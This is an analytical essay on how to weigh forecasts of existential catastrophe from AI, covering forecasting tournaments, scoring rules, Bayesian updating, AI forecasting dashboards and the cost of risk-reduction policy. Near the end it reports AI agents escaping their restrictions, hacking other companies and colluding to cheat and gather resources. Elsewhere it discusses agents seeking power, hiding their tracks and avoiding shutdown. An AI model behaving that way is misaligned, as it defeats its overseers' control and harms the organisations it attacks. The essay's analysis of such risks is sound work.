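The olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything, so anyone who had underestimated that general trend was bound to get several forecasts wrong at once. The ratio for the combined evidence is somewhere between 3.7 and 65.

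On climate technology, however, experts' forecasts were less accurate than superforecasters'. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. AI experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but in AI this made their forecasts less wrong. Their better forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general enthusiasm among experts for their own subjects, as well as knowledge of AI.

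Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet the typical participant beat neither a simple rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

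The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that several of the best performers in a separate contest run by Scott Alexander gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

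With only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, the check could easily have missed a weak relationship. It still counts equally against the claim that good forecasters have shown the risk to be low and the claim that the worried experts have earned more trust about extinction by making better forecasts about mathematics tests.

### Forecasts of AI since 2025

A more recent comparison also found that people underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

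| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
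| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

The last forecast was the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about 28 years earlier than they had expected. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and the conclusion suits him because he had argued in March 2025 that AI as capable as people might well arrive by 2030. But he also counts his own wrong forecasts, and the tournament showed the same pattern on questions he didn't choose.

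Forecasters did much better at predicting AI's effects on the economy. Most expected no large change in employment or national income by now, and there hasn't been one. This matters for estimates of catastrophe, which are also forecasts of AI's effects. A person can badly underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that institutions will adopt it slowly.

### From faster progress to greater danger

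Someone who was wrong about the speed of AI progress was not necessarily wrong about its danger. The superforecasters may separately believe that very advanced AI is far away and that people would probably survive its arrival. Recent events are strong evidence against the first belief but little evidence either way about the second.

A survey after the tournament helps to separate them. The organisers asked participants how likely human extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here meant roughly that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour.

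| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row includes only people who answered the later survey, so the superforecasters' figure is 0.225% rather than 0.38%. Their estimate more than quadrupled, to 1%, when they assumed AGI. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%, so anyone who relies on their low figure but now expects AGI well before 2070 should apparently move most of the way to 1%.

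But the fourfold increase probably overstates the effect. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey question did not specify a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%, and they had not been told to assume AGI. Some of the increase may therefore come from including other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

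The second row of the table is more informative because both groups answered the same question under the same assumption about when AGI would arrive. They still differed by a factor of six, compared with nine in the first row. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen afterwards, which scores on mathematics tests can't settle.

The tournament's other short-range questions didn't show which group to trust either. Morris reports that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to many of them while disagreeing strongly about the existential risks those questions were supposed to help predict. If both sides give an event a 70% chance by 2030, its happening gives no reason to trust one side over the other. The institute has since looked for questions on which the two sides' forecasts differ, including in a 2023 adversarial collaboration.

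How much a reader should change an estimate of 0.1% depends on how they reached it. Suppose they combined a 10% chance of AGI by 2100 with a 1% chance of extinction if AGI arrives. Raising the chance of AGI to 80% would raise their estimate to 0.8%. Another reader may have always expected AGI and reached 0.1% because they think people will be able to control it. That reader has no reason to change the estimate just because AGI seems to be coming sooner, unless they also think haste makes control harder.

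### What a score can measure

Even a long run of questions about catastrophes would teach us little about who is right, because of how small the probabilities are. A standard way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Graders average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

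| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 |

If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance has a squared error only 0.000099 lower than one who gave it 1%. On an election question, saying 51% instead of 50% for the candidate who wins lowers the squared error by 0.0099, a hundred times as much. In a tournament that mixes both kinds of question, a very small difference in skill at forecasting elections would outweigh a tenfold disagreement about catastrophes.

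The Brier score also does not penalize overconfidence about rare events very heavily. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores only 0.018 worse than one who gave it 1%, despite having thought it ten times less likely.

The likelihood ratio uses the evidence better. Suppose we start out undecided between two hypotheses about a class of disasters, one that each has a 0.1% chance of happening and the other that each has a 1% chance. Every time a disaster fails to happen, the ratio in favour of 0.1% is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After n independent questions with no disaster, it is

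(0.999/0.99)ⁿ

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of independent disasters a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens. After about 330 such questions, the likelihood ratio would reach 20 in favor of the lower figure, which would make us about 95% confident in it if we had started with even odds. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,300 questions, while distinguishing 1% from 10% would take only 32. If all 38 resolved questions in the tournament had been about disasters of this kind and none had happened, the ratio for 0.1% over 1% would have been 1.4.

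Even if 0.1% is correct, there is also a 28% chance that at least one of the 330 disasters happens, and each one that does would multiply the odds favouring 1% over 0.1% by ten.

The need for independent questions is an even bigger obstacle. An organiser could write 330 questions about AI disasters next year, one for each combination of country, company and type of accident. But if AI systems turned out to be well behaved, nearly all the disasters would be avoided for the same reason, so the questions would count as only a few independent ones. Asking one question a year for 330 years wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would take too long to be useful and the systems of 2036 will differ from those of 2026.

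Forecasts of extinction have a further defect, which is that survivors will never be able to grade one as having come true. The Brier score normally rewards honesty. If your real credence is p and you report q, your expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q equals p. With extinction, nobody is left to apply the first term. The remaining term is lowest when q is 0, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and cares only about their score should report 0%. Everyone who ever looks at the record will find that the people who gave the lowest probabilities have the best scores.

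Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback from tournaments is too slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They proposed reciprocal scoring as a supplement because organisers can grade it immediately. It gives people a reason to think carefully about what others believe, but it can't show which of two well-understood opinions is true.

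Forecasts of smaller AI disasters are easier to score. The institute's expert panel, for example, considers events that kill dozens of people fairly likely by 2050, and forecasts of such events could separate good forecasters from bad ones in reasonable time. The reader would still have to judge whether someone who predicts well how often such events happen can also estimate how likely one is to grow until it kills everyone.

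### AI systems as forecasters

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard on which leading AI models estimate the chance of various catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the dashboard uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

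According to the Forecasting Research Institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts run weekly. Each of the four models generates its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four answers.

The models' first published median estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe with AI as the immediate cause were 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's human experts had given 2% by 2050 a few months earlier. Estimates for 2050 also varied between models, with 1.5% from Opus 5 and 7.5% from GPT-6 Astra. The estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high when each model assumed that AI would advance faster over the next six months than it expected.

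These medians are very close to those of the tournament's AI experts in 2022, which were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The models may have arrived at similar figures by analyzing the evidence. They may also have anchored on the experts' figures, from their training data or web searches, much as Kauk suspected of the chatbots that answered 10%. In that case, the dashboard's forecasts aren't independent of the experts'.

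The Forecasting Research Institute takes the models seriously because of their record on ordinary questions. It runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions more often call for judgment about one-off events.

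Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the matter, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals working mostly alone, whereas superforecasters do better when they work in teams and keep updating their forecasts. It also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

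A contest that collected new human forecasts gave a result similar to the institute's. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. So on questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now roughly as good as the best people.

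The dashboard's 6% may be less reliable than those forecasts. The systems that reached parity are mostly specialised, with software built to gather and combine evidence for forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind them. Forecasting AI catastrophe also involves many conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one thing is if another happens. Tests about a year ago found AI systems significantly worse at these, and experts told Alexander that the systems still trailed the top superforecasters there.

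Alexander also points out that AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. An AI system trained on human forecasts could easily have learned to expect slow progress.

Superforecasters and the models also disagree about catastrophe, despite being equally accurate on ordinary questions. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the models' estimate in 2026 was nearly six times as high. Four years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, and asking superforecasters the same question again would show how much.

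The dashboard's weekly forecasts will not provide a track record soon. By the end of 2030, it will have published more than 200 forecasts of a catastrophe by that date, but a single outcome will settle them all. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome will favor a person's forecast of 0.1% over a model's forecast of 0.47% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.004.

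## What makes experts and sceptics change their estimates

Raising an estimate from 0.1% to 5% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53. Four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of about 2.7 each would together be enough. Forecasting records have supplied very little evidence of this strength, so any large change will have to come from other evidence.

Bayes' rule also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. If H is the claim and E is some evidence that may or may not turn up, then

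P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

Your credence today must equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.5% but thinks there is a 10% chance that the next few years will raise their estimate to 5%. That possibility alone adds 10% × 5% = 0.5% to the average, so their estimate would have to fall to exactly 0% in every other case. A 10% chance of rising above 5% would be inconsistent with an estimate of 0.5% today. To be consistent, this person must either lower the 10% or raise the 0.5%.

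Carlsmith (2023) states in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that the chance of your credence growing x times can't be more than 1 in x. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to it reaching 1%, and at most a 2% chance to it reaching 5%. Carlsmith applies this rule to Thorstad, whose estimate was one in five million. Anyone that confident must think there is at most a 1-in-50,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would justify 1%. If a very impressive new AI model would be enough to bring them to 1%, they have to be almost certain that no such model is coming, yet many sceptics expect impressive models.

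The rule also applies to people who say they will worry once the argument appears in a leading scientific journal. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next ten years, and it would raise their estimate of the risk to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

### When growing worry is reasonable

It can be reasonable to expect your estimate to rise. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then still a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". If it is, their estimate of catastrophe will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Today's estimate should be

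0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person has an 80% chance of raising their estimate by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32, so the expected change is zero.

People go wrong when they misjudge how they will react. From a distance, the same person might guess that seeing a scary-smart GPT-6 would leave their estimate at only 20%, which makes today's estimate 18%. Then the model arrives, much as they predicted, and their estimate jumps to 50%. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake with his estimate of 5%. He had given a 65% chance to the relevant kind of AI by 2070, which implied a risk of only about 8% if people built it. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that.

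A sceptic can reply that fear isn't evidence. Carlsmith accepts that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash beforehand just because they know they will think one likely once on board. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more of it by then, but he says this is a judgement call.

Some sceptics should expect to become slightly more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith got from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. Only one waterfall in ten would be big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that no sign will appear and your estimate will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. Similarly, a reader might reach 0.1% by giving human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving and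 a 0.2% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. As human-level AI gets closer, the reader's estimate should rise, but only to 0.2%, and raising it to 5% would take some further surprise.

Carlsmith warns against applying this rule too strictly to tiny probabilities. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later 1 in 10⁴⁰. Under the rule, they should have been almost certain they would never make that change, but the first number didn't reflect a worked-out belief. A reader who notices that their estimate of 0.1% was a bad guess should change it at once, without waiting for strong new evidence.

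### Eight weeks of argument

In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues found that months of discussion moved neither side much. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second study. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

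For eight weeks, the participants made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including some from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

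| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate moved as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would move it. Five of them raised their estimates because of something they had learned or reconsidered, and four lowered theirs. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. The two sides therefore persuaded each other even less than the changes in the medians suggest.

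Each side could list most of the other's main arguments, so not knowing them probably doesn't explain the result. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried experts' case left out its leading argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith's six steps provoked the same dispute over framing, and the sceptics may have understood only their own side of it.

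Another commenter thought the lack of movement counted strongly against the worried side, because an argument that can't move people with excellent forecasting records from 0.1% to even 1% or 2% after months of work probably isn't very good. The worried experts could say the same about the sceptics' arguments, which didn't persuade them either. Opponents who work together often fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of the scholars it surveyed said an adversarial collaboration had changed anyone's beliefs, while 24% said it hadn't and 41% said it was complicated.

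### What the two sides agreed would matter

The organisers also wanted to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250 and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart and expected the answer to bring them about 1.2 points closer on average.

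The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their estimates. Years of progress without one would reassure the worried experts.

A gain of 1.2 points can reflect a large change in a sceptic's view. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 1.2% would have raised their estimate tenfold but closed only about one point of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. Nobody could therefore have found a question whose answer both sides expected to close most of the gap by raising the sceptics' estimates.

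Questions about progress in alignment research mattered most to the worried experts' estimates, while the sceptics' estimates depended most on questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Economic growth and most improvements in AI's abilities, which people often argue about, would not have changed either side's estimates much. Both sides would have learned a lot from finding out that their own peers had changed their minds.

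The sceptics and the worried experts agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried experts a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Spread evenly, the sceptics' 30% is about 3.5% per century. Both sides thought that AI better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking would probably exist by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected it in 2450.

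The thousand-year question changed both the period and the outcome, so the agreement on it doesn't by itself show that the two sides mostly disagree about timing. Some of that agreement must come from including disasters that people would survive, but the broader outcome probably isn't the whole explanation. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

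One participant has complained that people routinely misread the study by quoting the sceptics' 0.12% as a general P(doom). The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy. That definition excluded a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI. The participant puts doom in the wider sense at 20–30% and extinction below 5%. They also guess that the sceptics would give higher figures now than they did just after GPT-4 came out.

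The organisers also chose the sceptics for their low estimates, so their median doesn't show what superforecasters in general believe. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics still thinks the result is informative, because people who started low could have found flaws in their reasoning and raised their estimates by a few percentage points, but didn't.

### Conditional trees

The institute has also developed a more systematic way to find useful questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate substantially. A conditional tree shows how much each event would raise or lower the estimate, given the events above it. In a tree for catching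 a disease, for example, vaccination might halve the risk, and exposure might then multiply the reduced risk by 3.5.

The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how the outcome would change their estimate of the risk. A question is valuable if its answer is uncertain and would change the estimate a lot. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 1% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues treat a question like this as roughly 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will occur.

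| What the question asks about | Average share of the uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems deprive many people in a country of their money, votes, movement or housing | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technology behind modern AI | 1.7% |
| By 2050, developers must try to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million | 1.6% |
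| Best question already popular on forecasting sites | 0.3% |

The new questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. A question about whether machines would match human intelligence scored only 0.14%, so people on those sites may be putting much of their effort into forecasts that would barely change a sceptic's view of extinction risk. The most informative event of all would be a disaster that had already killed many people.

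These scores are rough because only eight people supplied them, often after less than a minute per question, and all eight were relatively sceptical. The scores are also based on what people predicted would change their minds, and Carlsmith's experience suggests such predictions can be wrong.

### An hour with a worried speaker

People who know less about AI risk change their estimates more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience thought before and after a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares talked for 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

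Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (61%) gave the same answer both times.

| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
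| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern could arise because the arguments themselves moved people, since those who had already heard them had less to learn, or because newcomers were easier to sway. The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, although they had heard about an hour of discussion of a very difficult subject. The fall among self-described experts came from only two people.

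Anyone who goes to a talk warning of existential risk from AI can predict that a skilled speaker will probably make the danger sound more likely. They should allow for this by asking whether the case was stronger than a skilled speaker could have made for a false claim. If it wasn't, they have little reason to raise their estimate.

The study's audience was self-selected, it had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Some people may also have felt they were expected to give a higher second answer. The study shows even less about sceptics, because its lowest option was "under 5%", so a person who went from 0.1% to 4% would have counted as unchanged. The rise in the mean is roughly equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.3, which would raise an estimate of 0.1% to 0.13%.

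### Why Gowers and Christiano changed their minds

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, used to worry much more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he began to study the subject after Tsimerman left mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to join an advisory panel. He had avoided it partly because he feared he might feel obliged to act. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he had mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now calls this a "layer-1" argument, meaning one that occurs to people when they first think about a question, and says that anyone who relies on such an argument needs an answer to the standard replies.

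Gowers remains far too uncertain to recommend a particular view of the risk. Most of what he describes comes from replies to his objection that had existed for years but that he had not looked at, rather than from new evidence about the world. A reader whose 0.1% estimate rests on a similar first thought can't know how strong that thought is without looking at the replies to it. But people who were already worried introduced Gowers to the subject and gave him the book, so he may have met their arguments in a better form than the sceptics'.

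Paul Christiano had been thinking about the danger for years and changed his estimate for other reasons. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He gave two main reasons. The first is that AI might soon do all the work of AI research, which could make its abilities grow extremely fast. The second is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility.

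Christiano's one-year figure had risen from 4% to about 10% by mid-November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). If both figures are for the same outcome, this is a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in ten weeks, which would take the reader from 0.1% to 0.27%. His three-year figures, 15% earlier and nearly 50% later, aren't comparable. The later one assumes AI labs fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), whereas the 15% allowed for the chance that they would.

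Christiano's first reason is about how soon very capable AI will arrive, and his second is about how dangerous it will be. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. If his 10% is for a takeover by such a system and also assumes that nobody slows down, he must put the chance of a takeover at about 30% once the system exists. Someone could hold that 30% fixed for years and still raise their one-year estimate from 4% to 10% only because they now expect superintelligence sooner.

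### Faster AI and more dangerous AI

Many recent changes of mind are only about how fast AI will develop. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote in November that enormous changes might come within months instead of years, and that Christiano's interview had pushed him further towards this view. His opinion therefore isn't independent of Christiano's.

The experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have also come to expect more from AI. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence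 in 2047, slightly sooner than experts, who expect it in 2050.

AI's impact can be larger without being more harmful. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

The panel's later medians for a global catastrophe by 2100, which were 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, show how much speed can matter. A person who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance has an overall estimate of

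0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If they raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their total estimate becomes 6.8%. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, their estimate would not exceed 10%. To go higher, they would need evidence that capable systems would escape control, or that people would fail to stop those systems.

### One incident, two conclusions

Evidence about the control of AI arrived in the summer of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents at OpenAI began to escape their restrictions in May, got onto the internet, and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. The three writers see the incident as a sign that their book was right.

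A sceptic might draw the opposite conclusion, because the agents did limited damage compared with an existential catastrophe, people found out, and developers now know much more about what to fix. A world that has such accidents while AI is still weak enough to stop may be safer than one where everything looks fine until it is too late.

The psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in 2014 that two people can follow Bayes' rule, see the same evidence and move further apart if they disagree about some third fact that affects what the evidence means, so their divergence doesn't prove that either is reasoning badly. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on a popular podcast, separates disagreements over facts from disagreements over what causes what. Here both sides can accept the facts of the incident and disagree about whether accidents cause people to make AI safer.

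Suppose that both accept these invented probabilities of an incident like the one at OpenAI.

| | If AI will eventually cause a catastrophe | If it won't |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from AI accidents | 20% | 60% |
| People don't learn from them | 90% | 30% |

If people learn from accidents, most catastrophes will come from dangers that gave no warning, so a visible accident is good news. If people don't learn, an accident is mainly a sign that the systems are hard to control. For a worried person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and is 90% sure that people won't learn, an accident would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raise the estimate to 39%. For a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and is 90% sure that people will learn, the ratio would be 0.47 and the estimate would fall to 0.05%.

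Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that differences in interpretation had weakened their cruxes. Participants could agree on how likely an AI was to resist being shut down and still draw different conclusions if it did.

Even so, nobody is entitled to treat every event as support for what they already think. If an incident would make the sceptic less worried, a year without one should make them more worried. With these numbers, a quiet year would have raised the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.17% and lowered the worried person's from 20% to 6%. Few people on either side said in advance that a quiet year would change their estimates in this way. Carlsmith once heard a worrier say that evidence could make him more concerned but only abstract argument could reassure him. This is the same mistake, because if seeing some evidence would raise his concern, not seeing it should lower it.

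The two could also look for evidence about the third fact. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and that in August investigators found it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. If that is right, the sceptic should become less sure that people learn from accidents, and so less reassured by this one.

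## What a low estimate implies for action

Disagreement about a risk matters to a decision only if the people who disagree would choose differently. An official who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% can both support a cheap measure that clearly reduces the danger and reject one that would bankrupt the country. Whether they would disagree about a measure between these extremes depends on what it costs and how much of the risk it removes.

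### Where the decision flips

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They estimate that a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion and reduce the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value this reduction at $646 billion, even though they count only American lives, at $7 million each, and discount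 later benefits by 7% a year. Their argument doesn't require anyone to care about future generations.

The same method gives a threshold for AI alone. Suppose a measure costs the United States $400 billion today and removes a tenth of the chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. With 330 million Americans, $7 million per life and the same discounting, preventing a certain extinction would be worth

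330 million × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $1,174 trillion

For someone who puts the risk at p, the measure is worth p × 0.1 × $1,174 trillion.

| Credence in extinction within ten years | Value of removing a tenth of the risk | Worth $400 billion? | Share of the risk that a $10 billion programme must remove to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $12 billion | No | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | $117 billion | No | 0.85% |
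| 1% | $1.2 trillion | Yes | 0.085% |
| 5% | $5.9 trillion | Yes | 0.017% |

The $400 billion measure is worth its cost if the risk over the next ten years is above 0.34%. That threshold falls to 0.14% at $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, and to 0.07% if other countries also paid half the cost. A reader who puts the risk at 0.1% is close enough to these thresholds that ordinary choices about how to value a life can change the answer. But if that 0.1% covers the whole period to 2100 and is spread evenly, only about a seventh of it falls within the next ten years, and the measure is not worth its cost on any of these assumptions.

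The last column covers cheaper measures. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of their package for AI safety research and governance. A reader who puts the risk at 0.1% should support that spending if it would remove at least 0.85% of the risk, but nobody has measured what such research achieves. Shulman and Thornley's own figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar, perhaps rightly.

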